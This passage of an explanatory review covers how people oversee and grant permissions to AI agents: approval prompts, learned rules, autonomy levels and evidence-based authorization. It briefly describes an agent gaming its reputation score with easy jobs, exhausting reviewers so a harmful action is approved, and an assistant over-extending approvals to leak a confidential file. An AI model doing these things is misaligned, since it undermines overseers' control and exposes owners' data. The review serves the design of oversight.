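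These results seem to contradict Yan's, in which people who approved every action blocked slightly more overreach than people with automatic review. The difference probably comes from what happens after the reviewer flags an action. In Yan's experiment, the model detected all seven overreach actions and passed them to the participant, along with three required ones. People then approved 46% of the overreach. Claude Code's auto mode blocks the action itself and has the agent look for another way. If the reviewer in Yan's experiment had done the same, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also three that the user needed. The tasks also differed, since Yan's participants only had to supervise and read plain descriptions, whereas Anthropic's testers were writing code and had to judge commands.

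### Fewer prompts, or better ones?

If attention is limited, asking about everything may be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, worked this out in a simulation with 125 actions by a programming agent. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. The reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

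where C is the number the reviewer can handle without tiring. With C = 25, reliability falls to 60% after 45 requests and reaches its minimum of 20% after 65. Asking about all 125 actions then let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of the actions let through only 42%. An attacker can exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the system asked about nearly all the harmless actions, 50 of them were enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time.

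The result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real people. Anthropic's testers suggest that the formula overestimates people at the start, since it assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything. The best number of questions for an actual person is unknown. However, the simulation does show that an unnecessary ask rule can weaken later reviews. An owner who makes the email assistant ask before filing each newsletter uses up attention they may need to check the next message to a stranger.

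The wording of the prompt matters as well. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested requests that can look harmless on their own. In one of their cases, the user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows, which the user had said not to send. Eighty people judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

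| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Also the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

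With only 20 people for each kind of prompt, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The larger improvement came from adding information, including the person's own words. Hossain and colleagues added the restriction and the log together, so it's unclear which helped more. But the result suggests that even when a written rule doesn't settle a decision, the program can show it at the prompt to remind the person what they wanted. The fullest prompts took about twice as long to answer as the shortest, so people can answer fewer of them in the same time.

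### What replaces the prompts

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they gradually stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages. The company concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. It also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more input.

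The survey by Salerno and colleagues fits this account, since 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working, though 40% said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring. The reasons for interrupting also suggest that people are mostly managing the quality of the work. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

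Watching works well when the user can undo a mistake, as programmers usually can with code, but it doesn't help once the agent has sent an email. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible. Deciding early is most valuable for those few actions, and a never rule or a well-designed prompt for them would take little of the user's attention.

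Many programmers who write firm rules use them to remove prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any code and so give the agent nearly the same freedom. Yan's participants wrote more never rules than allow rules, but they had used their assistant for only a few minutes.

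Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Such permissions accumulate because each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and none of the systems had a principled way to narrow it again. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives some idea of the consequences. Of 290 reports about agents and people's files, 80 involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command without its effect on the files. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes trouble, because they leave out sessions in which nothing happened.

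A user who keeps an ask rule could check whether it still works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the person catches them. For example, the email assistant could occasionally ask to send a harmless dummy file to an unknown address. If the user approved it, they would learn that they had stopped reading the requests.

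## Can an agent learn a person's rules from past choices?

The participants in Yan's experiment had to fit their wishes into four broad categories, and they mostly chose "ask". An agent that has seen a person decide dozens of cases might offer much narrower rules, without the person having to write them. Learning rules for each person is only worth the trouble if people want different things, since the maker could set one policy for everyone if they all wanted roughly the same.

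### How far do people differ?

Some of the clearest figures come from smart homes, where a software agent runs the lights, heating and television. Ball and Callaghan (2011), in *Perceptions of Autonomy*, surveyed 159 people about who should make the home's rules, such as turning on the lights when someone enters a room. They described four levels of autonomy:

- Full: the agent learns rules from the person's behaviour and applies them.
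- High: the agent learns rules, but the person must confirm each one.
- Low: the person writes the rules, and the agent can suggest some.
- None: the person writes the rules without help.

| System | None | Low | High | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13% | 29% | 36% | 20% |
| Heating | 13% | 30% | 39% | 16% |
| Entertainment | 28% | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| Security | 13% | 29% | 33% | 24% |
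| Energy use | 3% | 28% | 39% | 28% |

No more than 39% of respondents chose the same level for any system, so a maker who set each system to its most popular level would still give about 60% of people or more a level they hadn't chosen. Over 80% of respondents said setting the level separately for each system would be useful or very useful. The sample was heavy on students and computer users, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other people, but people in a more varied sample would probably disagree at least as much.

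When respondents rated the four autonomy levels in the abstract, they found "none" the most useful and "full" the least, but when they chose levels for particular systems, "none" was the least popular. Asking people how much autonomy they like in general is therefore a poor way to set up an agent, and their choices in specific cases are probably a better guide.

Callaghan (2013), in *Intelligent Environments*, reports a follow-up in which 20 people, most of whom had never programmed, tried the four levels in a test apartment at the University of Essex. They wanted to control the television themselves but were happy to leave the air conditioning to the agent. The wrong music can be much more annoying than a slightly wrong temperature, and the agent was also worse at predicting music choices. Ball and Callaghan (2012), in *Explorations of Autonomy*, report that many participants kept control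 of the curtains because they worried that the curtains might open at an embarrassing moment.

People also expected their preferences to change, but in different directions. Some wanted to give the agent more autonomy once it had proved reliable. Others doubted their own ability to manage the house, so they wanted a lot of help at first and planned to take back control as they learned. A maker who assumes that every user will gradually delegate more would be wrong about the second group.

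### How repetition becomes a rule

The Essex agent learned its rules by counting how often a person repeated a choice. Each rule had the form "if the home is in this state, do that" and a confidence between 0 and 1. With the example values in the 2012 paper, a new rule starts at 0.1, gains 0.1 each time the agent sees the person do the same thing in the same situation, and takes effect at 0.9. If the person turns up the lights every evening, an agent with full autonomy takes over on the ninth evening (leaving aside a slow decay in confidence over time). At the high autonomy level, the agent can't raise a rule above 0.75, so from the eighth evening it needs the person's confirmation to add the missing 0.15. A rule that the person writes starts at 1 and never decays.

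Participants felt much more in control at the high level than at the full one, because the agent "put it in writing first". In *An Adjustable Autonomy Agent for Intelligent Environments*, Ball, Callaghan and Gardner (2010) tested an earlier version on a miniature room. The agent's confidence limit could vary like a volume control, and they imagined a mixing desk with one slider for heating, another for lighting and so on.

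In this design, a rule's confidence measures repetition, not how likely the rule is to be right. A learned rule also gains confidence whenever it acts on the home, whether or not anyone is pleased with the result. A bad rule can therefore look well established because it acts often, and a good rule for a rare event loses confidence. Participants also didn't want the agent to learn from their guests' habits.

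Counting past choices works well for the email assistant's newsletters, which arrive every day and do little harm if misfiled, but poorly for contracts, because the owner may send only a few a year.

In 2007, Karen Myers and colleagues described the Project Execution Assistant (PExA), which managed tasks and calendars in CALO, a large US research project on assistants that learn. Users could tell PExA what to do, and it also learned their scheduling preferences from the options they picked. Such choices show what a person likes in a schedule, but not whether the assistant may book the next meeting without asking. Someone who has picked Tuesday mornings four times may still want to see every invitation before it goes out. To learn an autonomy policy, an agent needs a record of what the person permitted.

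### Predicting the next permission

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, by Yuhao Wu and colleagues, tests how well a program can predict such decisions. 205 people in the United States trained an imaginary assistant. For each request, such as retrieving last year's tax filing, they saw which data the assistant would pass to which tool and chose "always share", "share but ask next time", "don't share but ask next time" or "never share". A quarter of the permission questions also included data that the task didn't need.

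People chose "always share" for 56% of the data in entertainment tasks but only 22% in finance tasks. Choices also varied widely within a domain. In travel tasks, people chose "always share" for 44% of calendar data but 18% of data from a cloud drive, which held things like passport scans. A single rule about "travel data" would be too broad for many of them.

Individuals were fairly consistent within some domains. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything in entertainment, and about as many did in smart-home tasks. In shopping, finance and travel, between 32% and 44% did. An agent can therefore learn a person's rules most easily where a single coarse rule would work almost as well, and has the most difficulty where the data is sensitive and people draw finer distinctions.

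Wu and colleagues combined two methods. In the first, a language model predicts a person's next decision, using their earlier decisions as examples and information about their age group, education, attitude to privacy and use of AI. The second, collaborative filtering, works like film recommendations. It uses everyone's decisions to learn a list of numbers for each person and for each request, then multiplies the two lists to score how likely that person is to grant that request. The program gives the high-confidence scores to the language model as recommendations, so the model can draw on the decisions of people with similar tastes.

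| Earlier queries with known decisions | Correct predictions | Refused data the program would share | Permitted data the program would withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

A few past decisions improve the program's predictions a lot. However, 69% of the decisions in the test were permissions, so a program that shared everything would be right slightly more often than the one with no history, while ignoring every refusal. For a person who cares about privacy, the third column is more informative than overall accuracy. Even with the full history, the program would share about one in seven of the items that people had said never to share.

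The program can decide only when its confidence is at least 0.91 and ask the person otherwise. Its accuracy then rises to 94.4%, but it covers only 25.9% of requests. Out of 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and ask about the other 74. This usefully reduces prompts but is still far from making permissions automatic.

The test was also easier than real use in one respect. Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers, because people meant the assistant to apply only those in future. When the task needed the data, people gave such answers only about 45% of the time. The rest were for one occasion, and nobody knows how well the program would predict those. People who hadn't made up their minds are presumably harder to predict.

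The program's accuracy varied by user and by kind of data. It was right more than 90% of the time for about a third of users, but only 49% of the time for one person, who shared freely in smart-home, travel and health tasks and mostly refused in social, finance and shopping ones. Wu and colleagues think that the program applied this person's habits in one group of tasks to the other. Across users, it withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where people had allowed sharing, and would have shared employment details in 28.6% of the cases where people had refused.

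Wrongly sharing data can do more harm than wrongly withholding it. If the assistant wrongly withholds a card number, the booking fails and the owner can step in, but nobody can take back a number once the assistant has shared it. Wu and colleagues suggest setting different confidence thresholds for different users and domains, and leaving out the kinds of data on which people disagree most. That would exclude passports and bank details, where a mistake would do the most harm, so the owner would still need to write rules for them or answer the prompts.

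### Turning a decision into a rule

A predictor like this one never produces a rule that the owner can read, but an agent can instead generalise from a decision and keep the result as a standing rule. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing such designs. They tested six "permission assistants", which involve the user in different ways, in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. Input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from an AI model could reduce the effort of deciding. But no design was best in every setting, and the results depended on whether the simulated user got tired of prompts.

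According to Yan, one of the Janus assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule that may not fit a later case. An example from Brigham and colleagues suggests why. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a relative or a stranger, and perhaps only the owner can tell. If the owner approves because they recognise a cousin's new address, an agent that learns "share reunion details with people who ask" has missed the reason for the approval.

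### Three approvals and a confidential file

The email assistant could make the same mistake with clients. Its owner's rule is that it must ask before sending anything outside the company. Over two weeks, the assistant asks to send three replies to clients about meeting times, and the owner approves them all. The assistant concludes that it may send all messages to clients. A fourth client then asks for current prices, and the assistant sends a spreadsheet without asking. The spreadsheet also lists other clients' discounts.

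The three approvals fit the rule that the assistant learned, but they fit many others equally well. Suppose the approved messages had five things in common: each went to a client, concerned a meeting time, answered a message from the recipient, had no attachment and went out during working hours. A rule could require any combination of these conditions, which gives

2⁵ = 32 possible rules

and every one of them permits all three messages. The fourth message meets three of the conditions but isn't about a meeting time and has an attachment. The 2³ = 8 rules that mention neither of these conditions would let it through, and the other 24 would not. "Allow all messages to clients" is one of the eight. Nothing in the owner's choices favoured it, because the owner had never seen a message with an attachment.

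A more careful assistant would start with the narrowest rule, which requires all five conditions, and drop a condition only when the owner approves a message that doesn't meet it. If the owner approved a scheduling reply on a Saturday, the assistant would stop requiring working hours. It would have asked about the spreadsheet. The owner has to answer more questions under this method and still has to answer them carefully, because one hasty approval of an attachment would remove the no-attachment condition for every later message.

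It would take thousands of approvals to justify the broad rule on approvals alone. Suppose each question costs the owner 0.2, as in the earlier examples, and leaking a confidential file costs 500. If the owner would catch every leak, letting the assistant send messages alone is worthwhile only if fewer than one message in 2,500 (500/0.2) contains such a file. Three harmless messages are far too few to show this. Even if 63% of messages contained one, three in a row would be harmless about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in 2,500 with 95% confidence, the owner would need about 7,500 messages without a leak. Adding "no attachments" to the rule removes this particular risk immediately.

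Similar failures have already occurred in products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, covering flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, an approval didn't cover what the agent actually did. In the other five, the facts behind an approval changed but the approval stayed in force. The spreadsheet case resembles the first group. The second would include a case where a client becomes the company's opponent in a lawsuit after the assistant has learned to write to them freely.

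The strictest position is in lecture slides from UT Austin: "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." An assistant that followed this would never extend an approval to a new message, so it would avoid this error but could not learn any rules from approvals. Salerno and colleagues recommend a less strict approach, in which permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. The owner's three approvals could then let the assistant send scheduling replies without making the sending of files part of every later request.

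### Asking the person to confirm

The assistant could also show its rule to the owner before using it, as the Essex agent did at the high level of autonomy. This helps only if the owner sees what new actions the rule would allow. "Always allow messages to clients?" sounds like a description of the last two weeks, so adding "This would also let me send files, and write to clients you have never emailed" would point out what the owner hasn't considered.

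People seem willing to accept such suggestions. Campus Technology's *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings* (2016) describes a trial of an assistant that recommended phone permissions by matching people to profiles. One profile denied social and finance apps access to location and contacts. Participants accepted most of the recommendations and kept most of the settings until the study ended. They may have been satisfied with the settings, or they may not have looked at the settings again.

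A person who accepts a suggestion may also take the blame when it goes wrong. In *Tariff agent*, Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2016) studied an agent for household energy tariffs whose autonomy people could adjust at home. Their findings suggest that users took responsibility for unwanted results of the agent's automated actions. This makes fair wording in suggestions more important. An owner who clicked "yes" to the vague version of the client rule might blame themselves for the leak, even though the assistant chose how far to extend their approvals.

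### What does an approval show?

All these methods use past choices as evidence of what the owner wants, but owners approve requests for different reasons. They may want every such message sent, may be agreeing only this once, or may not have read the request. People approve real prompts at very high rates, which makes the last possibility hard to dismiss. An agent that learns from a careless approval treats it as lasting permission.

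People also trust the agent's account of what it needs. When participants in the study by Wu and colleagues wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. An agent that reads those decisions as a general willingness to share, rather than a willingness to share what a task seems to require, will keep asking for too much. Participants were also more careful when they saw the assistant make mistakes. When it asked only for data it needed, 17% never chose "always share", compared with 26% when it also asked for data it didn't need. A record of permissions therefore reflects both a person's preferences and how competent they thought the agent was at the time.

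First choices can be wrong even by the person's own standards. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared people's decisions about smartphone permissions with a language model's. When the two disagreed, people who gave follow-up feedback preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. A program that copied their original decisions perfectly would have made a choice they no longer wanted in about half of these cases. Some of them may have deferred to the model, as people did with the imaginary assistant's requests, so their later answers don't necessarily reflect what they want any better.

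Refusals are probably better evidence than approvals, because a person in a hurry has little reason to refuse. Still, an owner who rejects a reply to a client may object to the recipient, the wording or the time of day, and a short follow-up question would settle which. The four answers that Wu and colleagues offered also let people separate a decision for today from one for the future. An assistant that learned only from "always" and "never" would have fewer examples, but the person would have meant each of them as a rule.

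Even a rule that the person intended can go out of date. Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried let users change earlier permissions, but most of the research systems did not. Being able to change permissions matters more for learned rules than for written ones, because the owner may not know that the learned rules exist. An owner who can see "allow messages to clients" in an editable list can exclude a client that is now suing them. If the permission exists only as a pattern in past decisions, the owner has to refuse enough new messages to outweigh the old approvals, and the assistant may send several more in the meantime.

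## How do user-set rules compare with fixed levels of autonomy and with authority that changes with evidence?

If an owner doesn't want to write rules or have the agent infer them from past approvals, a maker or an employer can set a single level of autonomy for the whole agent. Alternatively, a program can widen or narrow the agent's permissions as the evidence about it changes.

### Levels of autonomy

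Engineers used scales of automation long before language models. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank, who studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten levels, from a human doing the whole job to a computer doing it and deciding whether to tell the human. The engineering society SAE's better-known scale runs from level 0, where the driver does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A car must be more capable to reach a higher level, so people easily mistake the level for a measure of capability.

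*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role and keeps the model and tools the same at each. Its example is an agent that helps with a report on the use of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for searches or summaries. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over any part of it. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who comments on the agent's plan and drafts but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read an activity log and switch the agent off.

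The level 4 user can also list in advance which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. This is an ask rule, so a maker can choose the level and still let users set rules.

The essay proposes that a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The maker would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. To find the level, an evaluator would first run the agent without help, then add approvals, advice and closer collaboration until it passed. But an agent could fail the first round either because it lacks the skill or because its maker built it to wait for approval, so the test would mix skill with design, which the essay tries to keep separate. The essay points out that an agent that needs one simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as an agent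 that needs none. Since people approve most prompts, a level 4 certificate would offer less protection than it seems to.

### What will an organisation answer for?

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out a scale for ExxonMobil, the oil company where they work. Like KAoS, it separates what an agent can do from what it may do, but here a review team decides for a whole application. The team first rates the system's capability from C1 to C5, and the Allowed Autonomy Level cannot be higher than that number. The team then lowers the level, if necessary, until it judges the risk acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

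| Level | What the agent may do | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Run a single task when a person calls it | An error in one task, which that person corrects |
| A2, "instructions on" | Give advice that people carry out | Bad advice |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out a workflow under supervision, if a person approves each action or there is a way to reverse it or limit the harm | An unwanted action |
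| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within limits set in advance, including by irreversible steps | A mistake in the goal or the limits |
| A5, "mind off" | Make operating decisions under the organisation's policies | A gap in governance |

Under this scheme, an agent's level should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept. Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems, both running one level below their caps. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could work at A4, but a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data, so a supervisor approves the consequential steps. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

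Zheng and colleagues say the two deployments show that the framework manages risk effectively, but they report no error rates and no comparison with another arrangement. They also leave to future work the question of how much reviewers' judgements vary. That variation matters because they designed the levels so that different teams would reach the same answer.

### One level or several rules?

A single level fits the email assistant poorly. The table compares its owner's three rules, under a permissive default, with three of the ExxonMobil levels:

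| | File a newsletter | Reply to a colleague | Reply to a client | Delete permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's rules | Alone | Alone | Ask | Never |
| A2 | Suggest | Draft | Draft | Suggest |
| A3 | Alone | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| A4 without extra limits | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone |

A3 comes fairly close because it separates actions the owner can reverse from those they can't. But an email to a colleague is as hard to take back as one to a client, so A3 treats them alike. A3 also lets the assistant ask about emptying the trash, which the owner had ruled out. A4 would match the first row if the owner added the three rules as its limits, but then the match would come from the rules rather than the level.

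A fixed level, however, is much simpler to choose and check than a set of user-set rules. The four categories and three settings in Yan's experiment allow 3⁴ = 81 policies. A company would struggle to review each employee's choice among 81 policies, but it can discuss five levels, decide who supervises at each one, and compare many projects on the same scale.

An organisation can also write its own rules for each action. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that the development team sort an agent's actions into autonomous, advisory and prohibited tiers, which correspond roughly to allow, ask and never. In their hospital discharge example, agents may read charts and compare medication lists on their own. They may draft discharge instructions for a clinician but may never sign discharge orders or send the instructions to the patient. If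 chart data is still missing after two hours, the system must stop.

These rules are as fine-grained as rules set by a user, but a nurse who wanted a different boundary would have to ask the developers for it. That is probably right for a hospital, since a patient's safety shouldn't depend on which nurse is on duty. Arora and colleagues developed the scheme with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on a real system.

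### Permissions that depend on continued trust

A fixed level of autonomy, like a user's rule, stays the same until somebody changes it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) instead propose permissions that last only as long as the agent keeps the required level of trust. They imagine large markets in which agents pass work to other agents, including ones they have never dealt with. A user could not write rules for every agent that might end up doing the work.

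For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent would get standing permission if it met a condition that others can check, such as membership in an organisation or a reputation score above a threshold. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ended, sometimes after a person approved. One reason to limit access this way is that an attacker can trick an agent into misusing valid credentials, and an agent without standing access has less access to misuse.

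When an agent hands part of its task to a sub-agent, it would pass on only the permissions which that part needs. Suppose the email assistant gives the client's request to a separate scheduling agent. The assistant can read the whole mailbox and send mail, but the scheduling agent only needs to see which hours are free this week. If A is the assistant's set of permissions and S is the scheduling agent's, then

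S ⊆ A

and the set can only stay the same or shrink at each further step. An attacker who takes over the scheduling agent learns a few free hours but can't read the mail. The right to pass on permissions would itself need a permission, because an agent can be good at its own job and bad at judging other agents.

If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour, the system would cancel its active permissions throughout the chain. Reputation would also set limits, such as a cap on the value of transactions. An agent could inflate its score by accepting only easy jobs, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate skills. The thousand newsletters the email assistant filed correctly would then not count towards a credential for writing to clients. This is a proposal, and it depends on reputation records and monitors that somebody would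 have to build and protect.

### Evidence below a ceiling

A user-set rule can also put a limit on what evidence can unlock. In a design by Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, the user fixes a ceiling B, the set of effects the agent may ever have under this grant of permission. If the program proposes a set of permissions P′, the agent gets

P = P′ ∩ B

The email assistant's owner might put reading mail, filing it and sending scheduling replies in B, but at first allow the assistant only to read and file. A good record could later unlock scheduling replies, but no record could unlock permanent deletion, because it isn't in B. The program can remove permissions at any time without evidence.

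The user also lists which changes to the agent leave the grant in effect. The grant might stay in effect when the agent gains new memories but not when it gets a new model, so a model upgrade would suspend it even if the next action is harmless. A change in the task, such as moving from drafting replies to sending them, can also matter.

Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed the ceiling by changing itself. The proof assumes that a monitor outside the agent's control checks every protected action and never underestimates its effects. The proof doesn't show that actions below the ceiling are wise. If the agent can produce the evidence itself, for example by reporting its own test results, B is the only firm limit against an attacker. A cautious user should therefore set B as though the agent will eventually use all of it.

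Other recent proposals use different rules for gaining and losing autonomy. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), each of an agent's skills has its own level of autonomy, which rises only with evidence and a recorded human decision but falls automatically when quality drops. *Soei* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming agents, which would lose a level if, for instance, a model upgrade pushed an error measure past its limit. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a rule with different thresholds for gaining and losing authority, so an agent's authority depends on its history as well as its present condition. With a single threshold, an agent whose score hovered around it could gain and lose a permission several times a day.

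### Which evidence counts?

The most detailed scheme of this kind is assurance-conditioned authorization, which Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, built and tried on a trading agent. The program sets the agent's permissions in four steps:

1. It collects evidence, such as test results, logs and human reviews.
2. It keeps only the evidence that is both valid and applicable.
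3. It works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports.
4. It applies the policy of the user or organisation, which turns those claims into permissions, spending limits and approval requirements below a declared ceiling.

In step 2, a piece of evidence e counts at time t if

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. A test report can be genuine and up to date, and so valid, but describe conditions that no longer hold. Suppose the email assistant has sent 300 scheduling replies to a client without a correction, and its owner's policy therefore lets it send them alone. Then the client sues the company. The record is still genuine, but it comes from friendly correspondence, so it no longer applies and the assistant has to ask again. Nothing about the assistant itself has changed.

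The program can recalculate an agent's authority after a change in the agent (its model, prompt, tools or memory), the services it relies on, its surroundings, its behaviour or people's policies. It uses a map of which permissions depend on which evidence and conditions, and rechecks only the permissions that the change could affect. In one of Shajari's tests, changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority.

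The program also numbers each version of the agent's authority and rejects any action whose approval carries an old number. If the assistant queues a reply at nine and news of the lawsuit arrives at ten, the reply can't go out on the nine o'clock approval. The numbering is meant to prevent the kind of outdated approval that Santos-Grueiro found in agent products.

### What have the tests shown?

Shajari's trading agent placed orders with a simulated broker. In normal markets, it could place orders of up to $10,000 without human approval, below a declared ceiling of $30,000. When the market entered conditions that the agent's evaluation hadn't covered, the program ended live trading and let the agent propose only simulated orders of up to $1,000, which needed human approval. The agent regained its earlier authority when the market returned to normal. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the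 agent kept trading live after the same market change and with the same evidence, but with a $5,000 limit. The program also stopped an order with an outdated approval before it reached the broker.

These tests show that the program follows its own rules. They don't show that $1,000 was a sensible limit. They also don't show that the program would detect a market change, because Shajari fed each change in directly. Shajari didn't test evidence from the agent's behaviour, delegation to other agents, a real broker's systems, or a gradual increase in authority from a low starting point. An attacker might also plant false signs of trouble to keep reducing the agent's authority.

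Increasing autonomy gradually may be slow where the harm is rare but serious. At 20 messages a day, the email assistant would take 375 days to send the 7,500 leak-free messages needed to justify letting it write to clients on its own. If the maker replaces the model twice a year and the old record doesn't apply to the new model, the assistant will never reach 7,500. For such actions, the owner has to rely on other evidence, such as the maker's tests, or on a rule against attachments.

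### Four differences from user-set rules

| | User-set rules | Fixed level | Authority that follows evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know the agent's competence | The user | The maker or a review team | Whoever decides what counts as evidence |
| When permission follows a change in the agent | When the user edits the rule | At the next review | When the program detects the change |
| How much individual wishes count | A lot, within the available categories | Little | They can set the ceiling and the policy below it |
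| Who answers for a mistake | Often the user, in practice | The organisation that set the level | Unsettled |

Users know their clients but seldom have a record of the agent's errors. A review team can test both the agent and the whole system. In ExxonMobil's data system, each component rates C3, but together they can plan and carry out a repair, so the reviewers rated the combination C4. A user who writes rules one tool at a time could easily miss what the tools can do together. Authority that changes with evidence still needs an expert to specify what the evidence supports, for example that tests in English don't support a claim about German. If the expert forgets to specify this, the assistant keeps its permission to write to German clients.

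Recalculating the agent's authority took less than four microseconds on average in Shajari's benchmark, so almost all the delay would come from detecting the change. If a maker updates a model without announcing it, the program may not adjust the agent's authority at all. A user's rule also stays the same after an update. That is a weakness in an allow rule, because the agent may no longer have the competence that justified it, but a strength in a never rule, such as a ban on permanent deletion, which remains just as firm after an upgrade.

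Some rules reflect an owner's taste, so evidence of the agent's competence is no reason to relax them. For example, if an owner wants every word to a client to be their own, the ask rule should stay just as strict however good the agent's record is. Shajari's ceiling can include approval requirements, so this owner could put the rule there. A fixed level of autonomy can't include it unless the maker lets users add their own rules.

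Responsibility is clearest with fixed levels. At A5, for instance, the organisation that delegates authority is accountable for what the agent does. Arora and colleagues likewise keep accountability with the organisation. With user-set rules, blame can easily fall on the user, as it did with the energy-tariff agent that Alan and colleagues studied.

Evidence-based schemes spread the decision among the user, the people who wrote the policy and the people who supply the evidence. Shajari's design keeps a log for reconstructing what happened, but Shajari lists organisational accountability as an unsolved problem. For chains of agents, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent answer to the one that gave it the task. At set points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and get fresh authority from the user. They also warn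 against putting people in the chain merely to absorb liability. The email assistant's owner would be in that position if they had to approve a sub-agent's work without being able to see what it had done.
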